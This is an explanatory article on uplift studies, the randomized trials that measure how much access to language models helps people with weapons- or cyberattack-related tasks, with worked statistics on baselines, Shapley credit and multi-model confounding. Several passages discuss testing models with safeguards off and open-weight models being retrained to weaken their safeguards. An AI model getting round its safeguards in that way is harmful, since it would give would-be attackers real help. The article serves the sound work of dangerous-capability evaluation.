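# Measuring how much a single AI model adds to people's ability to carry out harmful tasks

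## What an uplift study measures

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to artificial intelligence changes what people can do. Researchers usually give an AI model to one group of people, withhold it from another, set both groups the same task and compare the results. Many of these studies test whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. Because letting participants do either would be unethical, researchers choose a harmless task that requires similar skills, or ask experts to grade participants' written plans, which no one carries out.

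Uplift is how much access to AI changes people's performance on a task, measured against a stated comparison condition. The word suggests improvement, but the change can be zero or negative, so *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) calls the term a misnomer. Organisations also use the term differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury et al., 2026) found that the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance, while the UK's AI Safety Institute reserves it for what bad actors could do with AI. OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, with no human involved.

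The comparison condition belongs in the definition because a model can be knowledgeable and still add nothing. If a clear set of instructions already sits on the first page of search results, a chatbot that recites it has changed little. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, accordingly count only what a model adds to public tools. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

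### Why a test score is not enough

Developers mostly test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmarks are easy to rerun on each new model, and for some years they helped show whether a model was dangerous, because a model that knew less biology than a biologist was unlikely to bring a beginner up to a biologist's level. That argument no longer holds. According to a February 2026 post by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties.

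A high score for a model is harder to interpret than a low one, because the person using the model still has to describe the problem properly, tell a good answer from a bad one and, in a laboratory, do the work by hand.

A medical study gives an unusually clear measurement of the gap between what a model can do alone and what people can do with its help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of a patient and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and to decide what the patient should do. Three language models given the full descriptions directly named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than a control group who used whatever they would normally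 use at home (mostly internet search). The groups did not differ significantly in how well they decided what the patient should do.

In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but participants often failed to include it in their final answer. Ordinary benchmarks did not predict these failures. A model could score above 80% on exam questions matched to the same medical topics where the people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another language model, predicted the human results only weakly. The three models date from 2024, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current systems. The general finding that people can fail to obtain or use much of the information a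 model could provide does not depend on the exact figures.

A benchmark that allows a single reply can also understate what people achieve with a model, because someone with an afternoon to spare can question the model repeatedly, check one answer against another and try again. Single-reply tests may therefore err in either direction, as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) points out, and the score alone does not show which.

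### How a randomized trial answers the question

A randomized trial measures people directly, assigning them at random to work with or without the AI. If volunteers chose their own group, those who were already good with computers might be more likely to choose the AI, and their better results wouldn't show that the model had helped. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody thought to measure. Any difference in the final results then comes from either access to the AI or chance, and statistical methods can estimate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference that large.

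For example, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience each attempt five tasks over eight weeks in a biology laboratory, without guidance from staff. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to the treatment group and 76 to the control group, using a program seeded from a public source of random numbers. The treatment group could use the internet and language models. The internet-only control group could use ordinary online sources such as search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube, but no language models. Firewalls blocked chatbots and search engines' AI summaries, and the study also barred email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend for help.

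An internet-only control suits misuse questions because a would-be attacker already has the internet. Other questions need other controls, so a study of programmers might compare an AI assistant with older autocompletion software. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said of controls that "it's always relative to something", and an uplift figure has no definite meaning without its comparison condition.

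Keeping such a control free of AI takes more effort each year. Search engines now include AI in their results, and some web pages are written by AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, lists this problem among the weaknesses of uplift studies. Participants in an internet-only control can also cheat by opening a chatbot at home, whereas patients in a drug trial usually have no way to get the drug privately. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasionally using AI tools, and excluding them did not change any conclusions. Where AI helps, its use in the control group makes the two groups more alike and shrinks the measured uplift.

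Participants know whether they have a chatbot, since no placebo for one exists, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. Under blind scoring, however, graders judge each result without knowing which group produced it. In the laboratory trial, participants handed in samples under coded labels, and couriers mixed the two groups' samples before anyone assessed them. In Gupta and colleagues' study, at least two technical and two operational experts scored each written plan without knowing whether a model had helped. Blind scoring matters most in studies like this one, where the result depends on expert opinion and a grader's hope of finding uplift could bias the scores.

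### A worked example

Suppose a trial puts 100 people in a control group with only internet access and 100 in a treatment group with access to one model. Ten people in the control group complete the task, and 18 in the treatment group do.

The simplest measure of uplift is the difference in success rates, here 18% minus 10%, or 8 percentage points. Another is the risk ratio, the treatment group's success rate divided by the control group's, here 18 ÷ 10 = 1.8. (The name comes from medicine, where the event being counted is usually a bad one.) Readers need the underlying rates as well as the ratio, because the same ratio can result from a much smaller difference. A model that raised success from 10 people in 10,000 to 18 in 10,000 would also have a risk ratio of 1.8, but the difference would be only 0.08 percentage points.

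Either number might owe something to luck, because another 200 people would have produced slightly different counts. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. It comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the trial, would produce ranges containing the true value about 95 times in 100. For the difference in success rates, the calculation starts from the standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary from one repetition to the next:

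√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100 + 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed 8 points, from about −1.6 to +17.6 points. For the risk ratio, statisticians calculate the interval the same way on a logarithmic scale and then convert it back, which gives about 0.87 to 3.70.

| | Internet-only control | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
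| People | 100 | 100 |
| Successes | 10 | 18 |
| Difference (95% interval) | | +8 points (−1.6 to +17.6) |
| Risk ratio (95% interval) | | 1.8 (0.87 to 3.70) |

The first interval includes zero and the second includes 1, the values that correspond to no effect, so by the usual convention the result is not statistically significant. The data are also compatible with a model that more than triples the success rate. Whether the upper end of the interval is low enough to be reassuring depends on how much uplift would matter, which researchers should decide before they see the data.

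This invented trial was also too small for its purpose. Power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant result when an effect of a given size exists. If the true success rates were 10% and 18%, the power of a trial with 100 people per group would be only about 37%. The researchers would need nearly 300 people per group to reach 80%, a common target.

Few uplift studies are that large. Among the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the people who ran them, the median study had 110 participants in total. Small samples are a bigger problem when success is rare, because a handful of completions in each group gives a very imprecise estimate of the ratio between the groups' success rates. Hong and colleagues chose their sample size expecting many more novices to finish the main task than actually did, so their trial lost much of its planned statistical power.

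### Safeguards and elicitation

The same model can give different results depending on its safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving harmful help. These include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. A trial with all safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer could get from the product, while one with them off comes closer to measuring what the model could contribute if the safeguards failed or someone found a way around them.

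Researchers who study misuse often want that second quantity, because a developer cannot sensibly decide how much protection a model needs by testing it with the protection already in place. Hong and colleagues, for example, used models without safety classifiers. Researchers also have a practical reason to test without safeguards, since companies adjust them without notice. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that while his team was still preparing its study, it began seeing many more refusals from what was supposedly the same model.

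Results obtained with safeguards on and with safeguards off are not interchangeable. Uplift measured with safeguards off may overstate what the public can obtain, while a null result (no statistically significant uplift) with safeguards on may reflect the filters rather than the limits of the model. Safeguards do not always make much difference to participants. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which left them on, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they wanted. However, this figure is based on self-reports about test questions, so it does not show that the same safeguards would fail against a request for help with an actual attack.

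Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through skill, prompting, tools and time. An uplift trial, as METR put it, measures the combined effect of what the model can do and how well participants use it. Everyone in the trial by Hong and colleagues received four hours of training in using language models before random assignment, yet 40% of the treatment group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed the novices who had access to them, so participants evidently did not get all the help the models could give.

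How much elicitation a trial should aim for depends on whose behaviour it is meant to represent. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires elicitation that minimises under-performance and also matches the abilities of likely misusers. These aims can conflict, since an unskilled misuser will not get the best out of a model. Users' abilities can also change with time. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might show little uplift now and much more after six months of learning the tools. A trial of beginners measures only their current uplift, but a company that releases a model also has to deal with any uplift they gain later.

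### Who needs the answer

The most immediate user of an uplift study is a developer deciding whether to release a model. Gupta and colleagues ran such a study on one unreleased model. Where the results met or came near the study's threshold for concern, most clearly in the radiological domain, the developer trained the model further, updated the system that screens its content, and tested again before wider release.

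Regulators also need to judge individual models. Under the EU's Code, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign up must assess the severe risks of each of their most advanced models before placing it on the market, decide whether those risks are acceptable and report to the European AI Office. The Code is voluntary, but it sets out one way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, names human uplift studies among the evaluations that can support the risk assessment.

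Developers also have to choose safeguards, and they keep making that choice after release. METR separates when a company should start building protections from when those protections must work reliably. The distinction matters because recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop. But a filter that is too strict turns away scientists with legitimate questions.

All of these users work on schedules that are poorly suited to trials. A company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it, and four new frontier models came out during the eight-week laboratory trial. METR concludes that running a separate trial for every release may be infeasible and that testing several models together is more efficient.

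A developer or regulator needs to assess a single model. But in both the largest public laboratory trial in biology, by Hong and colleagues, and the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, participants in the treatment groups could choose among several models.

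## What "the effect of one model" can mean

A trial in which people choose among several models measures the effect of the whole set. To estimate the effect of one model, a researcher must first choose a target comparison, which statisticians call the estimand. This is the exact pair of conditions whose difference the study will estimate. The same model can look dangerous under one target comparison and harmless under another, even when nobody disputes the data.

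Suppose that 5% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, 12% with the internet and model A, 12% with the internet and model B, and 13% with the internet and both models. These numbers are invented, and we treat them as true success rates, so the differences between them are not due to chance. Model A came out some months before model B.

Each model adds 7 percentage points on its own, but together they add only 8 because they mostly help the same people. In the simplest pattern that fits these numbers, 5 of 100 novices succeed without any model, 6 more would succeed with either model, 1 more only with A, and 1 more only with B. Real use could be more complicated, because people might also gain or lose by switching between models.

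### Four comparisons and the decisions they serve

The most familiar comparison is between using the model and using only the internet. For B, the difference is 12 − 5 = 7 points. A developer needs this figure to decide how much protection B requires, because it measures how much B could help someone who has no other model. It does not change when a competitor releases a new model.

A company about to release B may instead want to know what the release will change. It would then compare the models people already have with those same models plus B. With A already available, B raises success from 12% to 13%, an effect of 1 point. That figure assumes that would-be misusers can get A's help. If A's safeguards reliably block the task and B's do not, B's effect is 7 points again.

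Companies also retire old models when they launch new ones. Suppose one company makes both models and B replaces A. Comparing B with A gives 12 − 12 = 0 points, which suggests that the company's risk assessment and safeguards for A still fit B. But this result is reassuring only if A's own effect was acceptable, and A added 7 points to what people could do with the internet alone.

A regulator deciding whether to withdraw or restrict a model already in use would need to compare the success rate when all available models can be used with the rate when that model is removed. Removing B leaves A, so success falls from 13% to 12%, a difference of 1 point. Removing A also makes a difference of 1 point, although A added 7 points when it came out and no rival model was available. A regulator who examined the models one at a time might therefore leave both alone, even though withdrawing both would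 lower success by 8 points. A model can no longer be withdrawn once the public has downloaded its files.

| Target comparison | Model A (released first) | Model B (released second) |
|---|---|---|
| Against the internet alone | 12 − 5 = 7 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
| Added to the models available at its release | 12 − 5 = 7 | 13 − 12 = 1 |
| In place of its predecessor | no predecessor | 12 − 12 = 0 |
| All current models, with and without it | 13 − 12 = 1 | 13 − 12 = 1 |

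### Dividing the credit

One way to divide the joint effect between the models is a rule from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Under this rule, each member's share of what a group achieves is the average amount it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the members could join. B raises success from 5% to 12% (7 points) if it joins first and from 12% to 13% (1 point) if it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average, 4 points, and A's is the same.

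For any number of models n, the formula is

φ(B) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with B) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other models, including the empty set. Here |S| is the number of models in S, and v(S) is the success rate when people have exactly the models in S. With two models in total, both weights are one half.

Shapley values always add up to the joint effect, here 4 + 4 = 8 points. The effects against the internet alone add up to 14 points, and the effects of removing each model add up to 2. However, B's Shapley value of 4 points doesn't match the effect of any decision about B, since releasing it changes success by 7 points if A is unavailable and by 1 if A is available. Calculating Shapley values also requires a success rate for every combination of models, which means four conditions for two models and 1,024 for ten.

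A model's Shapley value also depends on the number of models counted. If A's developer released an identical copy of A under another name, nobody's chances would change, but B would come before both versions of A in only a third of the possible orders, so B's Shapley value would fall from 4 points to 3.

Eight people in the imagined hundred succeed because of the models, and six of them would have succeeded with either one. Crediting all six to B makes its effect 7 points, crediting them all to A makes it 1, and splitting them equally makes it 4. No further measurement could show which model deserves the credit for those six, so none of these figures is the single true effect of B.

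The choice of comparison can change whether a model's uplift is judged large enough to matter. Suppose a developer decides in advance on a margin, the smallest uplift that would matter, of 5 points. B's uplift is above the margin when the comparison is with the internet alone, but below it on every other measure. Researchers should therefore choose the target comparison, like the margin, before they see the data. Otherwise a developer could pick whichever comparison produces the result it prefers.

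### Marginal risk and open models

Much of the argument over baselines comes from the debate about open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download. People who favour releasing weights often point out that dangerous information was already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned that point into a procedure for assessing marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing the weights adds to the risk that already exists.

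The assessor begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause which harm and how. The assessor then works out how large the risk already is without open models and how well existing defences handle it, before presenting evidence that open weights add to the risk. Finally, the assessor analyses how hard the added risk would be to defend against and states the uncertainties and assumptions involved.

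This framework still leaves a choice of baseline. A related policy brief, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), measures the marginal risk of open models relative to either closed models or pre-existing technologies. In the example, if B is open and A is closed, B adds 1 point to what people can do with A and 7 points to what they can do with older technology. Someone who claims that B's marginal risk is low has to say which baseline they are using.

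Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, partly because defenders can use AI too, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, against which they saw no easy defence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* has since announced, in September 2026, that the company's Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Astra is not an open model, but progress on that scale means the low software rating for open models needs a fresh assessment.

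Kapoor and colleagues also found that many earlier studies of open models had skipped some of the framework's steps. They concluded that those studies could not establish an increase in risk on their own, not that the studies were wrong. They did not present the framework as a complete basis for release decisions, because it does not compare the added risk with the benefits of openness or account for the downsides of keeping a model closed.

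More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models. It also warns that a comparison made on release day does not show how much harm an open model could eventually cause, because people can train the model further and weaken its safeguards. If B is open and A is closed, a comparison made with both models' safeguards on could become misleading as soon as someone removed B's.

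### When the baseline moves

If developers compare each new model with those already available, the baseline changes with every release. Suppose nine more models follow B, and each adds 1 percentage point to the success rate people could reach with everything available before it. The success rate rises from 13% to 22%. With a 5-point margin, each release passes, yet the success rate is now 17 points higher than with the internet alone.

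An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. Small steps are also harder to measure. A trial needs about 245 people per group to detect a rise from 5% to 12% with 80% power, but about 17,000 per group to detect a rise from 12% to 13%. With a moving baseline, a developer could honestly report no statistically significant effect in trial after trial while the total effect kept growing.

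One response is to freeze the baseline at a fixed date or a fixed set of tools. Small gains then remain visible as they accumulate, and no developer can make its model look safer by waiting for a competitor to release something similar. But a frozen baseline becomes less realistic with time. Researchers cannot easily give participants the internet of several years ago, and Paskov and colleagues warn that outdated baselines may no longer reflect the conditions people face. A frozen baseline also becomes less informative once A crosses the threshold, because every later model at least as good as A will cross it too, regardless of how much that model changes.

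Another reply is to report both comparisons. In the example, the developer would report that B adds 7 points over the internet alone and 1 point over the internet with A. This requires more groups in the trial, and someone still has to decide how to weigh the two numbers. It is still the better reply, because it shows readers both the accumulated risk and the contribution of the latest release. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted studies to describe the technology that AI displaces and to match the baseline to the decision at hand. A study that reports both comparisons can provide a suitable baseline for more than one decision.

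### How current rules choose a baseline

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a fixed baseline for biological and chemical risks. A model reaches the "High" threshold, which requires safeguards before release, if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so this baseline resembles an internet-only control. B would score 7 points on such a test no matter how many other models were available. The framework's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research uses a 2024 baseline instead.

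Other companies' models matter later, when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient and an internal advisory group considers the risk those models already pose. If a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

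If different companies made A and B, each could argue that dropping its own safeguards would add only 1 point, because the other model was available anyway. But if both did so, success would rise by 8 points. The requirement to stay more protective prevents both companies from using OpenAI's clause to justify weaker safeguards by citing each other's model, since they cannot each be more protective than the other.

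The 2021 wording reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. Changes may follow, because OpenAI announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. The company still used the framework to classify Astra in September. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

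Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective from 8 July) applies its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to models that could replace rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote gives "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of what "otherwise" means. This fixed baseline includes early chatbots such as GPT-4, which OpenAI's 2021 baseline leaves out. Anthropic's threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons refers only to significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds and gives no date.

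Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. It promises to analyse the "remaining absolute risk" from each threat, meaning the risk left after its own protections, and it may add a marginal analysis. If it judges the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers' models, it must explain how its models and protections compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its assessment. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

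This comes close to reporting both comparisons, but earlier versions of the policy were stricter. They committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that commitment, on the grounds that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Readers of a risk report can now see both kinds of analysis, but Anthropic decides how much the marginal argument should count.

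The policy also uses a form of the comparison with a predecessor. Between regular reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. Several small improvements can therefore add up to require a new analysis if Anthropic has not published one for any model in between.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets a company use a model that has already met the Code's requirements as a reference point. A new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than the reference model is exempt from some duties, including independent external evaluation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company also need not publish summaries of the new model's safety framework and model report. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk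 published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that simultaneously releases Claude models of three sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar protections to the two smaller models, the smaller models need little further work.

In the running example, B matches A exactly, so B might qualify if A had passed a full assessment. But similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, and equal scores do not guarantee that people will achieve equal results. The provision could also let risk rise gradually if a model approved by comparison could serve as the reference for the next one. Requiring every reference model to have passed a full assessment would prevent that.

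## Why access to several models hides the effect of each

The calculations for models A and B relied on four success rates: 5% with the internet alone, 12% with A, 12% with B, and 13% with both. A trial that compares an internet-only control with multi-model access, in which participants choose freely among several models, would measure only the 5% and the 13%. It would have no group with access to only A or only B, and a developer or regulator needs at least one of those two 12% rates to assess B's effect.

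### One treatment, several versions

Statisticians define an effect by comparing what would happen to the same person under different conditions. A novice might fail with the internet alone, fail with model B and succeed with model A. These are the novice's potential outcomes, and A's effect on this novice is the difference between succeeding with A and failing without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because the novice attempts the task under only one condition. A randomized trial therefore compares group averages, using the control group's success rate to estimate the rate the treatment group would have had without AI.

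This reasoning requires each person to have one definite outcome under each condition. The statistician Donald Rubin named this requirement the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). It rules out interference, where one person's outcome depends on what other people received. It also rules out multiple versions of a treatment that would lead to different outcomes for the same person. Researchers can limit interference by keeping participants apart, but multi-model access has several versions by design, because a participant may use A, B, both or neither.

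*Extending the sufficient component cause model to describe the Stable Unit Treatment Value Assumption* (Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell, 2012) illustrates the problem with an imaginary trial of cycling for weight loss. The researchers assign people to ride 30 miles a week on a local path without noticing that part of it is flat and part hilly. Some people would lose weight only on the hills, where they work harder, and others only on the flat, where they ride faster. The result therefore depends on how many people rode on each part and how many would respond differently to the two.

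Surgery raises the same issue, because surgeons differ in skill. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011) point out in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* that a patient who cannot choose the surgeon may care most about the average result across all surgeons. A hospital deciding whether one surgeon should keep operating needs that surgeon's own results. A developer deciding how to protect B likewise needs B's own results, but a multi-model trial measures the average across models.

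### The argument and five possible worlds

For two models, the argument runs as follows:

1. The effect of one model is a difference between two success rates, at least one of which belongs to a condition where people have exactly one model.
2. A trial with an internet-only control and one multi-model group measures the success rate with no models and the success rate with both.
3. Those two rates are compatible with many different success rates for people who have exactly one model.
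4. The trial therefore cannot determine the effect of either model, however many people take part.

The five invented worlds below prove the claim about compatibility, since all of them would give the same trial result of 5% in the control group and 13% with both models.

| World | Internet alone | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A helps | 5% | 13% | 5% | 13% |
| A and B help different people | 5% | 9% | 9% | 13% |
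| A and B help mostly the same people | 5% | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| Neither helps alone, but cross-checking does | 5% | 5% | 5% | 13% |
| A helps a lot, but half the people use B instead | 5% | 21% | 5% | 13% |

In the cross-checking world, each model makes so many plausible mistakes that a novice with only one makes no progress, but a novice with both can trust the answers on which the models agree. In the last world, B is useless, but half the participants choose it and never open A.

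Compared with the internet alone, A adds 8, 4, 7, 0 or 16 points, depending on the world. With a margin of 5 points, A's uplift is large enough to matter in three worlds and too small in two. The effect of withdrawing B varies even more. Withdrawal would change nothing if only A helps, but would remove the entire 8-point uplift if people need both models for cross-checking. In the last world, it would raise the success rate from 13% to 21%, because B's users would switch to A.

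A larger trial would measure the 5% and the 13% more precisely and leave the middle columns as uncertain as before. In algebraic terms, let a be the effect of A alone, b the effect of B alone, and c whatever people gain or lose by having both rather than the sum of the separate effects. The trial shows that

a + b + c = 8,

which is one equation with three unknowns. The cross-checking world solves it with 0 + 0 + 8, and the world where the models help mostly the same people solves it with 7 + 7 − 6. With ten models there would be far more unknowns and still only one equation.

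Kelly and colleagues describe internal validity as whether researchers can credibly attribute a difference between groups to access to a specific AI system. In a well-run trial of several models, researchers can credibly attribute the difference to access to the whole set, but even careful randomization doesn't let them attribute it to any one model.

### What usage logs can show

If the study's software records which model each participant used, an analyst could compare people who used model A with people who used model B. But participants chose their own models instead of being randomly assigned one, so a difference in results could come from differences between the two groups of people rather than between the models.

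Suppose 1,000 people have access to two models, A and B, and each person does equally well with either. The 400 who are skilled with computers succeed 25% of the time and the other 600 succeed 5% of the time, so the overall rate is again 13%. Skilled people happen to prefer B.

| | Used A | Used B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | 25 of 100 succeed | 75 of 300 succeed |
| Other people | 20 of 400 succeed | 10 of 200 succeed |
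| Everyone | 45 of 500 (9%) | 85 of 500 (17%) |

Compared with the control group's 5%, model A appears to add 4 percentage points and model B appears to add 12, but either model alone would add 8. With a 5-point margin, an analyst who relied on the logs would clear A and restrict B, although the two are interchangeable.

Here the analyst could fix the error by comparing skilled people only with other skilled people. VanderWeele and Hernán prove that this kind of adjustment can recover the effect of each version of a treatment if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the version they received is unrelated to how well they would have done. Some people of every kind must also have used each model.

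A survey at the start of a trial can record computer skills, but it can't record how participants later switch models in response to how the work is going. Suppose 100 people all start with A. Ten succeed and stop. The other 90 switch to B, which helps three of them succeed. In the logs, everyone who used only A succeeded, while only 3.3% of the people who used B did, which is below the control group's 5%. B appears to reduce people's chance of success because the only people who used it had already failed with A.

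Statistical methods exist for cases where participants switch models in response to earlier progress, but they require a record of everything that influenced both the decision to switch and the final result. A chat log contains the participant's questions but may not record that an experiment was going badly or that the participant had lost patience. The amount of use is also hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how heavily participants used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells. That could mean that extra use brought little benefit, or that struggling participants asked more questions.

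Even with a complete record, the analyst has to assume that choosing a treatment has the same result as receiving it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* questions this assumption for breastfeeding. Mothers who choose to start may continue for a different length of time from mothers who start because of an intervention, so their babies' weights at three months may differ too. Likewise, someone who knows model B is available may give up on model A sooner than someone who has only model A.

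### Before and after a new release

New models often come out while a study is running, as happened during both of the large biology studies of 2026. Comparing results before and after a model's release may not isolate that model's effect.

Suppose participants attempt a series of similar tasks, doing half the tasks before B comes out and the other half after. The treatment group has A from the beginning and gets B when it is released.

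| | Before B's release | After B's release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-only control | 3% | 7% | +4 |
| Treatment group | 9% | 17% | +8 |

The treatment group's success rate rises by 8 points, but the control group's rises by 4 points without using B, presumably through practice. Subtracting the control group's gain leaves 4 points. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, gives the effect of adding B only if the two groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount.

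That assumption is doubtful in an uplift study because the treatment group is learning to use A as well as to do the task. Zhang and colleagues found that, on most of their tests, the scores of people with AI rose during the hours they spent on a problem, while the control group's scores barely moved. If the same happened over a whole study, some or all of the 4 points could come from growing skill with A.

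The comparison also requires that nothing else relevant changed around the release, such as an update to A, and that participants started using B soon after they got it. If all of that held, the 4 points would be the effect of adding B to A. The trial would still not show how much B adds for people who otherwise have only the internet.

A mid-study release also affects the main result. Paskov and colleagues explain that if everyone in the treatment group receives the change at the same time, the comparison with the control group can remain valid, but it measures the effect of a system that changed during the study. If only some participants have the new version, participants are receiving different treatments, which threatens internal validity.

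### Group assignment as an instrument

Economists often study treatments that people choose for themselves, and one of their standard tools for this is the instrumental variable. An instrument changes which treatment people take but affects the outcome only through that treatment. Random assignment to a trial group can serve as an instrument.

In a single-model trial, an instrument can correct for people who never open the model. Suppose assignment to the treatment group raises the success rate by 8 points, 80% of that group use the model, and nobody in the control group does. The average effect on the people who used the model is 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 points. The general formula, which Kazemi and Olsen (2024), in *Instrumental variable analysis with categorical treatment*, set out, is

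effect = (difference in success rates between the groups) ÷ (difference in the share of each group using the model).

When effects vary between people, the formula applies to those whose use of the model depends on their assignment. It also requires that nobody does the opposite of what their assignment encourages.

Now suppose the treatment group has two models, and half the people use only A while half use only B. For simplicity, let each model have the same effect on everyone, a for A and b for B. An overall uplift of 8 points means that

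0.5a + 0.5b = 8, or a + b = 16.

If access to models A and B together raises success by 16 points, A could add 16 points and B nothing, each could add 8, or A could add 20 while B lowers success by 4. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that researchers need at least as many instruments as treatments to separate the treatments' effects, because otherwise the equations can have infinitely many solutions.

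Mei, Fan and Guo (2026), in *Identification and Robust Inference for Multiple Treatments with Possibly Invalid Instruments*, describe the same problem geometrically. If we plot a on one axis and b on the other, one instrument narrows the possible answers to a line. A second instrument can give another line, which crosses the first at the answer. But if both instruments change only how many people use A, they give the same line. Researchers would then need an instrument that shifts people between the models, such as random assignment to a particular model.

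An analyst might try to get a second equation from the existing data by splitting the participants into subgroups. Suppose 75% of science students use A and 25% use B, while the proportions are reversed among humanities students. AI raises success by 10 points in the first subgroup and by 6 in the second:

0.75a + 0.25b = 10 and 0.25a + 0.75b = 6.

The only solution is a = 12 and b = 4, which holds if each model helps both kinds of student equally. But the data would be the same if A and B were equally good and both added 10 points for science students and 6 for humanities students, and the trial can't distinguish these explanations. A single equation would also be enough if earlier research had already established one model's effect, since the analyst could then solve for the other.

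Applying the single-model formula to A while ignoring B does not help either. When only one model is available, anyone who turns it down must go without, but here someone who turns down A may use B or neither model. Kazemi and Olsen show that the formula generally gives the wrong answer when people have these three options.

Some researchers group related treatments together instead. Nibbering, Oosterveen and Silva (2026), in *Instrumental variables with treatment clusters*, examine this approach for university subjects, which economists often divide into science and technology versus everything else. They show that an instrument can then recover a weighted average of the effects of individual subjects, which gives more weight to a comparison between two subjects when the instrument moves more people from one to the other.

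The average has a causal meaning only if the instrument does not also move people between treatments that are grouped together. In an uplift trial, the grouped treatment would be "any AI model", and the condition would fail for a control participant who secretly used B but would have used A if assigned to the treatment group. A trial that keeps its control group away from AI avoids this problem, but its result is still only an average over the models people chose. If 90% of them used A, the result would provide little information about B.

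### Null results and dilution

Suppose a multi-model trial with a 5-point margin produces a null result, with a 95% confidence interval for uplift of −3 to +4 points. If all the models together add no more than 4 points, it seems to follow that no single model can add more than 4 either.

This conclusion assumes that people with access to all the models do at least as well as they would with any one model alone. That assumption is safe if extra models never hurt performance and people find the best one for the task. When people settle on a weaker model, the measured effect is smaller than the strong model would produce alone.

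Imagine that A raises success from 5% to 15% when it is the only model available, an effect of 10 points. B adds nothing. In a trial that offers both, a random half of the participants use A and the rest use B. The treatment group's success rate is then

0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 5% = 10%,

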